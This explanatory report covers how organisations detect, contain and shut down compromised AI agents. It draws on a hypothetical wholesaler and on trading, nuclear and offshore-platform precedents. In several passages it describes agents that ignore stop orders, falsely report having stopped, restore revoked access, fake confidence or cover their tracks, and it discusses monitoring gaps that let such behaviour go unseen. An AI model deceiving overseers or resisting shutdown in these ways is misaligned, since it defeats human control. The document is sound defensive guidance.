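Staff should carry out whatever shutdown the manager chooses without the agent's help, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions may ignore an order to stop or falsely report that it has stopped. The services it uses can still reject its requests. A checklist on the website AI Investigations describes this approach as "Cut the hands, not the brain", and starts with revoking the agent's tokens at each service.

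Staff need a way to stop the agent that the agent cannot interfere with. ASD recommends barring agents from changing their own privileges, and the AI Safety Institute proposes a separate control interface with higher privileges than the agent has. If the wholesaler's IT contractor could revoke the agent's access only through an account that the agent also administers, the agent could restore it. Staff in a hurry may well run the stop procedure twice, and Dehghantanha adds that doing so should not cause new problems and that stopping must never require the agent to finish a risky action first.

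The wholesaler calls the bank first because the £10 million is there. The IT contractor then removes the agent's right to change the supplier file and its access to email. The supplier websites come last because each supplier has to cut off access to its own site, which could take all day, and because a false order for lettuce does less damage than a false payment.

The next step is to find the other copies of the agent. Refused logins are a better guide than the compromised agent's own list of its sub-agents, which is unreliable. An attempt to log in with a key an hour after it was revoked means that either a copy is still running or someone has stolen the key. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends switching off automatic forwarding and synchronisation and making shared storage read-only, so that copies can't pass hostile instructions to one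 another.

Scheduled jobs are easy to forget because nothing is running when staff look. If the agent books a payment on Monday for Friday and loses its access on Tuesday, the bank will still send the payment on Friday unless the finance manager cancels or holds it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency warns of lingering access and unintended activity when organisations do not decommission agents promptly and securely.

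None of this requires destroying the agent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which covers systems much more dangerous than a purchasing agent, accepts that a system may survive in containment as long as it can no longer operate freely.

### Half-finished transactions

Cutting the agent off will interrupt some of its work. Suppose it has sent a payment to the bank and loses its connection before the bank replies. Its records show the invoice as unpaid. If a clerk pays it now, the supplier may get paid twice, but if the clerk assumes the payment went through, the supplier may get nothing.

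*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts blind retry, which repeats the action and can create a duplicate, with reconciliation, which treats the result as unknown until the service provides evidence of what happened. For the wholesaler, the evidence is the bank's own list of payments. If the payment is on the list, the clerk marks the invoice as paid, or asks the bank to recall the money if the account looks wrong. If the bank has received the instruction but not yet acted on it, she puts it on hold. She should add the invoice to the manual queue only when the bank has no trace of the payment. Buyers need to do the same with orders by asking each supplier what it has already agreed to deliver.

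A transaction is in a safe state once staff know where it stands and nothing will move it further without their consent. Reaching that point for 150 payments may take a morning. Returning the agent to a copy saved before the trouble began avoids this work, but it leaves the bank's records unchanged. The agent then has no record of payments it made after the save, and may make them again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research that found five ways such rollbacks fail, across five agent frameworks, and demonstrated double payments and unauthorised email forwarding. A rollback can also restore permissions that staff have since withdrawn.

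Some newer systems record a compensating action for each step, such as a refund request for a payment, and carry out these actions during a rollback. This helps with honest errors if the compensating actions exist and succeed. For example, a supplier may well refund a duplicate payment, but a refund request will not recover money sent to a thief.

### Saving evidence without losing time

Evidence about an agent disappears at different speeds. The AI Investigations checklist starts with the live session, which includes the text the agent is working on, then covers the program's memory, local files, the provider's logs, records of the tools the agent used, and finally whatever the agent left in the outside world. It recommends suspending the program instead of ending it, which stops the program but keeps its memory in place for investigators to copy. Customers usually cannot suspend an agent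 that runs on its vendor's computers, so they need to ask the vendor to preserve the session before it expires.

Investigators need a record of the agent's parts as well as its actions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends saving a hash of every part, from the model to the policy settings. A hash is a short code computed from data, and computing it again gives a different result if anyone has altered the data.

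Much of this evidence exists only if the company decided to keep it. Microsoft points out that AI systems often keep few logs and delete them quickly to protect privacy, which limits what investigators can later establish. The wholesaler could, for instance, keep full records of the agent's dealings with suppliers for a month but leave out personal data about its own staff.

Saving evidence before stopping the agent is risky if the agent can still do harm during the copying. At £417,000 an hour, a compromised agent could take £69,000 in the ten minutes that copying needs. With an 8.3 percent chance of compromise, the expected cost is just under £6,000. That could be worth paying for records that might spare the wholesaler a needless £200,000 shutdown, but the wholesaler can usually avoid the cost by having the finance manager ask the bank to hold the payments before the contractor copies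 the memory.

The conflict is harder to avoid when the stop itself destroys the evidence. Once its keys stop working, an agent may keep retrying and fill its limited working text with error messages, which push out the hostile email that steered it. Staff can prevent this if they are able to suspend the program as they cut its access. If they can't, the choice depends on how much harm the agent could do while they copy the working text. For a theft as fast as the one at Cloudflare, they should cut access immediately and accept the gap in the record. If the agent is miscounting tins of tomatoes, they can let it run until they have made the copy.

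Repairs can destroy evidence too. If a contractor finds a planted instruction in the agent's memory, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining it and tracing what the agent derived from it before deleting it. A false account number in the supplier file, for example, may already have passed into the finance system, and without the original entry nobody can tell which payments relied on it. Investigators should also wait to question the agent. The AI Investigations checklist warns that the agent's explanation would contaminate both the record and the investigators' memory of events.

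### Plants that cannot simply stop

Cutting the agent's access first makes sense in an office, where an unpaid invoice can wait. In a plant, the agent may be the only thing adjusting a pump or a valve, and when its commands stop, the equipment may hold its last setting or switch off. Either can be dangerous, for example if a cooling pump switches off while a chemical reaction is still producing heat.

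*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers operational technology, meaning the computers that monitor or control physical processes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in December 2025 with eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the US. The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and they want operators to set thresholds for when it does so. They also tell operators to include plans for bypassing or replacing an AI system in their existing safety procedures.

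Suppose the wholesaler had a second agent that adjusted the refrigeration in its cold store to save electricity. The traditional automation would be an ordinary thermostat. If staff suspected this agent, they would switch the compressors to the thermostat first and cut the agent's access a moment later. If they cut access first, the compressors might stay at the agent's last setting, which a compromised agent could have chosen to spoil the food. Staff would also check a separate thermometer, since the agent might have altered the refrigeration system's readings. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including their own senses.

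The safe state differs from plant to plant, and often requires some equipment to keep running. A cold store is safest with its doors shut and its compressors running, and some furnaces are safest at a low, steady heat. CISA advises operators to establish a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so they can tell when to restore a system from backup.

Several of the principles make a later stop less risky. Large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such plants, so the devices that prevent an explosion should keep working when staff switch the agent off. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system and the AI has no standing access to the plant. Operators who cut off such a system lose only its advice. The agencies also tell buyers to ask whether equipment with built-in AI can run without a constant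 internet connection. If it can't, blocking a suspect agent's network traffic could stop the machine as well.

CISA also warns that AI can generate false alarms that cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents. This is a reason to be careful about automating stops in a plant, even though automatic limits on a payment agent cause little disruption. For the cold store, an automatic switch to the thermostat would be reasonable because the thermostat can run it indefinitely, but an automatic power cut would not be.

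### Letting the agent repair its own damage

Responders could save time if the agent detected and repaired its own mistakes. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built a system for this in *AIR*. A developer writes rules in near-ordinary English, each with a trigger, a check and a repair. For example, one rule has the agent check, each time it runs code, whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy, looks for others and abandons its original task. It then writes itself a new rule that blocks similar plans before it acts on them.

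The researchers tested AIR with GPT-5 on a coding agent, a simulated household robot and a web-browsing agent. They gave the agents risky tasks and counted only the tasks in which something went wrong.

| | Coding agent | Household robot | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Detected | 542 | 143 | 44 |
| Average time to detect | 7 seconds | 9 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Average time to repair | 11 seconds | 22 seconds | 26 seconds |

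AIR repaired more than 90 percent of the incidents the researchers considered repairable. When they removed the written repair instructions and let the household robot work out its own repair, its success rate fell from 92 to 81 percent. The rules the agents wrote for themselves also worked well. On 100 risky tasks, the coding agent caused 54 incidents in the first round, 6 in the second and none in the third.

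But most of the coding agent's incidents, 445 of 567, could not be repaired. They fell into 18 of the 25 categories, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online, for which the researchers did not score repairs because nothing could undo the harm. AIR checks each action after the agent has taken it, so the first theft or deletion goes through. The wholesaler would gain much more from holding a payment before it goes out than from detecting it seven seconds later.

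AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 3.5 percent. Even at the wholesaler's 1 percent rate, most alarms are false. AIR's checks also made safe tasks take about 40 percent longer.

AIR's most serious limitation when an agent is compromised is that it relies on the agent itself to judge whether something has gone wrong and to repair it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on how well the agent reasons, and suggest passing cases to a person when the agent reports low confidence. That would help with a confused agent, but one under an attacker's control could report high confidence, skip the repair or use it to cover its tracks. Even an honest repair can hinder an investigation. One of AIR's example rules has the agent delete a phishing email, which may be the best evidence of who was trying to steer it.

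AIR is therefore better suited to an agent's honest mistakes than to a suspected compromise. The wholesaler could let its agent cancel a duplicate flour order, but the bank should keep control of the hold on payments, and any suspicious email should go into a folder the agent cannot open.

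## Writing stop rules in advance and giving someone authority to use them

The wholesaler's purchasing manager can use a quiet afternoon to plan a hold on payments, followed by a full shutdown if phone calls don't clear the agent. But the alarm may come at half past five on the Friday before Christmas, when she is on a train. Whoever is on duty will clearly see the disruption from stopping, because lorries are waiting and a care home is on the phone. The theft will be easier to overlook, because it is only an 8.3 percent probability and nobody is calling about it.

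Fear of blame also discourages stopping. The person on duty knows she will be blamed for the disruption if she stops a clean agent. If she lets it run, it will turn out to be clean eleven times in twelve, and she will learn that waiting works. A stop rule moves the decision to a time when these pressures are weaker. It also makes the owners who approved it answerable for a needless stop, so a junior employee has less to fear from making one.

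Staff on the spot may know something the rule doesn't account for, for instance that the finance manager raised the agent's payment limit that morning, so they should have some freedom to depart from it. They should be free to stop the agent on evidence that the rule doesn't mention. If the rule says to stop and they want to keep the agent running, they should need a second person's agreement and a written reason, because they will be under pressure to continue.

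### Seven tests of a stop rule

A stop rule is credible if it has all of the following:

1. An observable trigger. Staff or software can see it happen without asking the agent. A changed account number is observable, whereas "suspicious behaviour" is an opinion.
2. A stated threshold, such as a number of changes or a sum of money.
3. A deadline that runs from the trigger. If it runs from the moment someone feels sure, it may never start.
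4. A default for when the deadline arrives and doubt remains. The wholesaler will need it often, since its phone calls fail to clear the agent more than half the time.
5. A named person with authority to act, and a deputy. Authority includes the practical means, so the bank must accept this person's instructions.
6. A defined scope, covering which agents, keys and operations stop and which carry on.
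7. Regular drills, including some outside office hours.

Here is a poor rule for the wholesaler's ordering agent, of a kind that many companies would approve without discussion:

> If the agent shows signs of serious compromise, management will take appropriate action as soon as practicable, including suspension where necessary.

A better one is longer and duller:

> If the detector raises an alarm, or the agent changes the bank details of three or more suppliers within 24 hours, the duty buyer has 15 minutes to have the bank hold all payments to new accounts and to switch off the agent's right to edit the supplier file. A clerk then uses the phone numbers in the original contracts to call the suppliers receiving the day's ten largest payments and any whose details changed that week. If any of them has not confirmed its account number within an hour of the trigger, the duty buyer revokes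 all the agent's keys and halts ordering, payments and stock updates. The cold store and loaded lorries carry on. The duty buyer needs nobody's permission. If she does not answer within five minutes, the warehouse supervisor acts. Staff practise this every three months, once a year at night.

| Test | Poor rule | Better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Observable trigger | Fails: staff must already have concluded that the agent is compromised | Passes: staff can see an alarm and count changes |
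| Stated threshold | Fails: "serious" has no number | Passes: one alarm, or three suppliers in 24 hours |
| Deadline | Fails: "as soon as practicable" can mean Monday | Passes: 15 minutes for the hold, an hour for the shutdown |
| Default | Fails: doubt leads to more discussion | Passes: one unconfirmed account leads to a shutdown |
| Named person | Fails: each manager can wait for another | Passes, if a rota names the duty buyer for every shift |
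| Scope | Fails: it is unclear what "suspension" covers | Passes |
| Drills | Fails | Passes, if the drills happen |

Before the better rule would work, the manager had to get the bank to add the duty buyers to its list of people who can order a hold, and get the IT contractor to set up a switch that the buyers could use without his help.

She also had to choose the threshold of three. Suppose the agent normally changes one supplier's details a week, at random. Two or more changes would then fall on the same working day about four times a year by chance, and three or more about once in three and a half years. False alarms will be somewhat more common than this because suppliers in the same group may switch banks together. A thief who knows the rule can also avoid this trigger by changing two suppliers' details a day, though the detector and the phone calls may still catch him.

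A drill shows whether the deadlines are realistic. If the bank takes 40 minutes to place the hold instead of 15, a thief has 25 more minutes to steal money at £417,000 an hour. With an 8.3 percent chance that the agent is compromised, the delay costs an average of about £14,000 per alarm. The company could spend that money on a faster arrangement with the bank.

### Combining detectors

The wholesaler's single detector goes off about four times a year, usually as a false alarm. Chemical plants and power stations have the same problem and often address it by installing several detectors. Engineers can set the plant to stop when any one detector raises an alarm, when a majority do, or when all do.

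Suppose two detectors monitor an agent, each raises a false alarm on 1 percent of clean days and misses 10 percent of compromises, and their errors are independent. If either alarm is enough to stop the agent, a clean day passes without a false stop only when neither detector raises an alarm, so the false-stop rate is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent. The chance that both detectors miss a compromise is 0.1², or 1 percent. If stopping the agent requires both alarms, the false-stop rate falls to 0.01², or 0.01 percent, but the rate of missed compromises rises to 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, because a miss by either detector is enough to prevent a stop.

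With three detectors and a majority vote, a false stop needs two or three of them to be wrong at once:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

The same calculation for misses gives 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent. The last two columns below apply these rates to the wholesaler, assuming a compromise on one day in 1,000, a £10 million loss from each compromise it misses and a shutdown costing £200,000 after every alarm.

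| Detectors needed to stop the agent | False alarms (share of clean days) | Missed compromises | Chance that an alarm is real | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1% | 10% | 8.3% | £1.16 million |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 1% | 4.7% | £1.56 million |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 19% | 89% | £760,000 |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% | 77% | £195,000 |

The two-of-three rule is by far the cheapest here, not counting the price of the extra detectors. It gives a false alarm about once every nine years. The either-of-two rule makes sense when stopping costs very little. For a partial stop that prevents 80 percent of the loss, either-of-two beats two-of-three only if each stop costs less than about £7,000. An hour's hold on payments to new accounts might qualify.

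A majority vote also lets staff take one detector offline for repair, but they have to decide how to count it in the meantime. If they count it as silent, both of the others must raise an alarm to stop the agent, and the system misses 19 percent of compromises. If they count it as an alarm, either of the others can stop the agent.

All these figures are wrong if the detectors make the same mistakes. If the wholesaler buys three monitoring products that all run on the same language model, a hostile email worded to get past one may well get past all three, and the company in effect has a single detector with a 10 percent miss rate. Three different models that read the same payment log can also all miss an attack if the agent can edit the log. Innocent events can cause simultaneous false alarms too, since unusual order volumes in the December rush could set off every detector that watches volumes.

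If even a tenth of each detector's errors come from a cause that affects all three, the false-alarm rate for two-of-three rises from 0.03 to 0.12 percent, or from about one false stop every nine years to one every two. Misses rise from 2.8 to 3.3 percent. Safety engineers therefore give detectors separate sensors, cables and power supplies, and often have them measure different things. The wholesaler could use the bank's own list of new payees, the IT contractor's network log and a nightly comparison of the supplier file with the protected copy. These three have little in common, though all of them could still miss a theft that moves slowly enough.

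### Limits and kill switches in automated trading

Securities regulators have required brokers to restrain fast software for more than a decade. In the US, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), the market access rule, requires a broker to set credit or capital limits in advance and to reject any order that would exceed them, looks like a duplicate, or has an unreasonable price or size. The broker must keep its financial limits under its own direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule does not mention a kill switch. It was already in force when Knight Capital's software malfunctioned in 2012, so the existence of a rule is weak evidence that a firm can stop its software.

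European trading firms must also have a kill switch. Under the European Commission's *General organisational requirements* (2016), which have applied since January 2018, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all markets. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. The trader in charge and a risk team that does not report to the trader both watch the algorithm in real time. The firm must periodically test whether staff with enough authority can reach one another outside trading hours. Every year, it must also review and test its continuity arrangements, including those for shutting an algorithm down.

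One of the Commission's requirements is a good example of shutting down by default. Once a strategy has repeated itself a preset number of times, the trading system must switch off automatically, even if nobody is watching, and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

The kill switch can be a mixture of switches and procedures. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU securities regulator's answer to a question about the requirement, allows this provided that one decision by the firm can withdraw every order at once. The wholesaler's bank, email and supplier websites need separate calls, but the duty buyer should be able to start them all without waiting for three other people to decide.

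In 2024, ESMA and national regulators examined how firms had set up such limits and found that practices often differed and were not always robust. In response, ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. A soft block works as a warning that a trader can override, though ESMA recommends requiring an active step first, such as retyping the order. A trader cannot override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, until the firm has thoroughly reviewed the limit behind it. The trader also may not avoid the block by splitting a large order into smaller ones.

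The wholesaler's controls limit each payment but not the total, so slicing can get around them. ESMA considers limits on individual slices insufficient and expects firms to check the running total too. It also expects a firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent or help. A company that rents an AI agent would be wise to ask for the same right in its contract.

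These rules do well on most of the seven tests, but they leave each firm to choose its own thresholds. That can work for trading, because every order has a price and a size, and payments are similar. A numerical limit is much harder to write for an agent that answers customers, since one email with the wrong attachment may do more harm than a thousand ordinary ones.

### Automatic reactor trips

A nuclear reactor's protection system can shut it down without human approval. Sensors measure conditions such as the reactor's power and coolant pressure. When enough sensor readings pass a preset limit, typically two of three or two of four, the system inserts control rods that end the chain reaction within seconds. Operators can also order this shutdown, called a trip or scram, by hand. The fuel keeps producing heat afterwards, so the cooling pumps have to keep running.

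NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally, lists 779 trips at American reactors since 2011. Operators ordered 315 of them, and the other 464 were automatic. American reactors average about 50 trips a year, or roughly one per reactor every two years. Over the last five years, reactors have taken about 11 days on average to return to full power after a trip, and part of that time was presumably spent repairing whatever caused it.

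It is harder to tell how many of these trips were unnecessary. The 779 may include trips caused by a faulty sensor, trips after a real fault that would have done no harm, and trips that prevented damage. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, compiles its own record from plants' event reports. Its staff consider factors such as whether the reactor was running and whether the shutdown was planned, but an unplanned trip may still have been necessary. The trip count is therefore an upper limit on the number of false alarms, and quoting it as a false-alarm rate would overstate how often the sensors are wrong.

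The NRC also tracks unplanned trips per 7,000 hours of operation, counting both manual and automatic trips. This is a reasonable way to find plants where things often go wrong, but it could discourage operators from ordering a trip, since a sensible precaution worsens the plant's score as much as a mistake does. Operators still ordered 40 percent of the trips in NukeWorker's tally, which suggests that the measure has not deterred them much. A company that scores its managers on how rarely they stop an AI agent would create the same incentive, probably without the nuclear industry's training to offset it.

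The industry tolerates many stops because a missed accident could be catastrophic and because a trip leads to a state that engineers have planned for. Its limits also rest on physics that doesn't change. An AI agent's normal behaviour can change with the next software update, so a company would have to revisit the agent's limits far more often.

### Piper Alpha

Good detectors are of little use if the person able to shut down operations thinks the decision belongs to someone else. On the night of 6 July 1988, an explosion hit Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. People on Tartan and Claymore, two of the platforms connected to it by pipeline, could see it burning but kept sending oil and gas. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, the crews did not feel empowered to shut down production without instructions from shore.

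According to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, a high-pressure gas line from Tartan burst at about 22.20, twenty minutes after the first explosion, and released about three tonnes of gas a second. Another gas line burst at 22.50, and the line to Claymore burst at 23.20. The disaster killed 167 people. The judge Lord Cullen's public inquiry had to reconstruct the night largely from the testimony of survivors and witnesses because most of the physical evidence had sunk, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin.

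According to an account of the pipelines on the engineering blog moonmetrix, an earlier stop on Tartan and Claymore would almost certainly not have averted the Piper disaster, because the connected platforms could not have released the pressure in the gas lines quickly enough to make a real difference. Shutting the oil lines sooner probably would have helped. The first explosions also cut communications between the platforms, according to the blog, which delayed the shutdowns. This fits with the crews' reluctance to act alone, since people who believe they need instructions are left waiting when the emergency disrupts communications.

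Authority alone would not have dealt with the gas already in the pipes. Piper also needed valves on the seabed that could separate the pipelines from the fire. According to The Press and Journal, Cullen told a conference in 2018 that management had rejected such valves as impractical and had not accepted that a disaster of this kind would happen. A company can make the same mistake with an AI agent by giving the duty buyer full authority to stop payments but no way to reach the bank at night.

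Each platform's manager controlled production on that platform, but production on one could feed a fire on another. BTW Media argues that the platforms needed explicit, rehearsed rules for a major emergency at a neighbour. Companies whose agents trade with one another are in a similar position. Suppose a dairy phones a wholesaler to say that a hijacked agent has been sending out the dairy's invoices. The wholesaler's own agent is working normally, so the wholesaler's alarms won't go off and the agent will keep paying. The wholesaler's stop rule should let the duty buyer suspend all dealings with the dairy based on that call, because acting on a hoax would lose the company only a day's yoghurt.

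Colonial Pipeline's supervisor had standing authority to shut down without asking, which the crews on Tartan and Claymore felt they lacked. That authority is only useful if people are still willing to use it after the first false alarm. If the wholesaler's owners reprimand a duty buyer for a stop that followed the rule, the next duty buyer will phone for permission first, even though the rule doesn't require it.

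### How stop rules fail

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a London trader at Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong box and created an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), Citigroup's system displayed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, which showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden. Within 15 minutes, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe, several share indices had dropped sharply for a few minutes, and the bank had lost $48 million. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large banks, fined Citigroup a total of nearly £62 million.

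Citigroup had limits, alerts and two monitoring teams, and the case shows in unusual detail how such safeguards fail. The original mistake was a person's, and nobody had hijacked anything.

The team that normally watched these trades was on leave and had handed over to a desk that usually watched clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about very large orders and escalated none of them, as it was busy phoning around and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that a second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. This team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

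An alert that can wait in an inbox should therefore have a time limit, after which an operation stops automatically. The wholesaler's bank could automatically hold payments to new accounts if neither the duty buyer nor the warehouse supervisor responds within ten minutes. Alerts are more likely to go unanswered when it is unclear who is responsible for them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten trading firms it examined had adequate limits on orders, but some had not properly defined or documented who was responsible for those limits.

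Letting the trader override blocks did the most damage. Hard blocks, which the trader could not override, stopped $248 billion of the order, but the trader dismissed all the soft blocks with one click. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard limit on the total size of such orders since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order.

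At the wholesaler, an override would most likely be a phone call from the managing director telling the duty buyer to keep the lorries moving. Banning overrides would be unrealistic, and sometimes the director will be right. The Commission's trading rules offer a workable compromise. A firm may release a blocked order only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has checked it and a designated person has authorised it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a review of practice by the body that oversees US brokers, adds that staff should record why they released an order and that a supervisor should review those reasons separately. Under similar rules, the managing director could still overrule the duty buyer, but would need the finance manager's agreement and would have to sign for the decision.

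Thresholds tend to rise over time, often for good reasons. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 5 percent. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the limit to 15 percent to avoid repeatedly interrupting normal trading. Markets calmed down, but nobody reviewed the limit for more than two years. During the incident the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at the old setting. Citigroup restored the 5 percent limit four days later.

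FINRA has found other brokers that failed to make sure temporary increases were reversed, and it recommends reviewing any automatic controls that restore the old value. If the wholesaler raises its threshold from three changed suppliers to six for the December rush, the software should restore it to three on 2 January unless someone renews the change. Otherwise a thief could alter five suppliers' details every day for the rest of the year. In its briefing, ESMA expects firms to count how often each limit is triggered and to use the figures when they review it. A limit that has not been triggered for two years may be well chosen or far too loose, and a test with a fake order can help show which.

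Attackers can also exploit a stop rule by setting off false alarms. Someone who wants to disrupt the wholesaler or extort money from it then does not need to take over the agent. Suppose the detector goes off whenever an incoming email contains hidden instructions, even when the agent ignores them. If every alarm causes a partial stop and half lead to a full shutdown, each one costs the wholesaler £110,000 on average. Ten such emails, sent on different days at almost no expense, would cost the company about £1.1 million.

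A better shutdown trigger depends on what the agent does rather than what it receives. If the agent reads a hostile email but changes no bank details, the company can block the sender and carry on. If it does change them, the alarm is genuine because someone is steering the agent. It also helps to require two of three separate sources to agree before a shutdown, because an attacker then has to fool two at once instead of the one he would need if either of two sources could trigger it.

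An attacker can also provoke alarms to prepare for a theft. After the fifth needless stop in a month, the owners will be tempted to raise the threshold or switch the detector off, and the attacker may be waiting for that. Or he may want the shutdown itself, because clerks who pay invoices by hand from an altered supplier file will send him the money. A run of false alarms with a common source is evidence of an attack, even if the agent has not been compromised. The wholesaler could respond by keeping the hold on new accounts in place until the run ends and having a person read incoming emails before the agent does. This would slow the agent down, but the attacker could no longer force a full shutdown, and a real theft would be no easier.

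## Whether published rules for AI say when to stop

The wholesaler's manager had to write her own stop rule, and she would have found little to copy. Most of what AI developers and governments have published about controlling AI covers which models a company may release or whether staff can switch an agent off, and very little specifies when staff must do so. Checking this material against the seven tests of a stop rule (an observable trigger, a threshold, a deadline, a default, a named person, a defined scope and drills) shows how much is missing.

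### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced the clearest published rule on 18 August 2026, weeks after its test models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a staged monitoring system. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators examine the model's tool use, its reasoning where available, and the whole sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

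If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The rule's best feature is that it defaults to a pause if half an hour of searching is inconclusive. At Knight Capital, the search went on while the trading continued. But the deadline suits OpenAI's work better than it would suit a trading firm's. It would have stopped Knight's trading only 15 minutes sooner and saved perhaps $150 million of the $460 million loss.

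OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring first detecting the activity, which can extend the full delay before a pause from 30 minutes to an hour. A pause after an hour could have interrupted the break-in at Hugging Face, which lasted hours, but it would have come far too late to stop the three-minute theft at Cloudflare.

The rule covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model uses tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. On 7 August OpenAI determined that a stronger model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it extended the monitoring to everything Astra does with tools. These were OpenAI's own research workloads, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the rule would also protect a company that uses a rented OpenAI model to pay its suppliers.

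OpenAI has not published a definition of a critical security boundary or stated publicly how likely a violation has to be before anyone gets paged. "The activity" could mean one training run or every copy of the model. Three teams receive the page, but OpenAI doesn't say who decides if they disagree, and it doesn't mention practising the procedure.

The word "conclusively" matters most. Suppose the wholesaler adopted the same standard. When its alarm goes off, there is an 8.3 percent chance that the agent is compromised. If its phone calls clear half of clean agents and one in ten compromised agents, an agent that passes still has a 1.8 percent chance of being compromised. That is just below the wholesaler's 2 percent threshold for a stop, so the manager could reasonably carry on, but few people would call the result conclusive. If staff followed the rule literally, they would pause after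 almost every alert, and most of those alerts would probably be false.

OpenAI probably doesn't need to state how much doubt it will tolerate before pausing a training run, because a pause loses time but engineers can usually resume the run from a saved copy. A wholesaler has more reason to state its limit, because deliveries missed during a shutdown can't be made on time later.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said that the figure reflects internal research and that customers would not pay for the extra computing. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total overhead.

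For most operators, monitors would cost little compared with the losses at stake. If the wholesaler's agent costs £36,000 a year to run, each monitor would add £7,200 at OpenAI's rate. Moving from one monitor to a two-of-three vote would require two more, which would cost £14,400 a year and save about £965,000, based on the earlier figures. However, the wholesaler couldn't copy OpenAI's design, because customers seldom have access to the internal activity of a model they rent. Its monitors would have to judge the agent by its words and actions, and three monitors that missed the same problems would save much less.

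METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in October 2026 that it had found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. These gaps matter because a 30-minute limit that starts with an alert has no effect if no alert is raised.

OpenAI has also described a monitor that can pause a session before anyone checks for a real problem. It follows a model through long tasks and looks for signs that the model is getting around a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. It alerts the user, who may let the work continue if the alert was false. Pausing first is better whenever a pause causes little disruption, since a compromised agent does no further harm during the check. But the decision is left to the user, who wants the work finished and may know nothing about security. OpenAI gives no threshold for this monitor either, and no second person has to agree to a restart.

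### Rules about releasing a model

AI developers' best-known safety policies deal with an earlier decision, whether a model is safe enough to build or release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest in early December.

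Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It then delays as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It then delays until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

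A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace and automated research is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, effective computing power that normally grows ninefold in a year would have to grow 81-fold in the same time. This test is unusually specific, but nobody could observe such a change in an afternoon, and a hijacked purchasing agent would never trigger it.

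Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on development and deployment plans. If their case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and an independent trust must also approve the decision. They base these decisions on reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. That pace is reasonable for decisions about a new model, but too slow for decisions about an agent that may be compromised, which must be made the same day.

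Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next capability level. An earlier version of the policy also listed "developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios" among its commitments, but the governance measures in version 3.4 do not include such procedures. The company may still have them, but outsiders can no longer hold it to that commitment.

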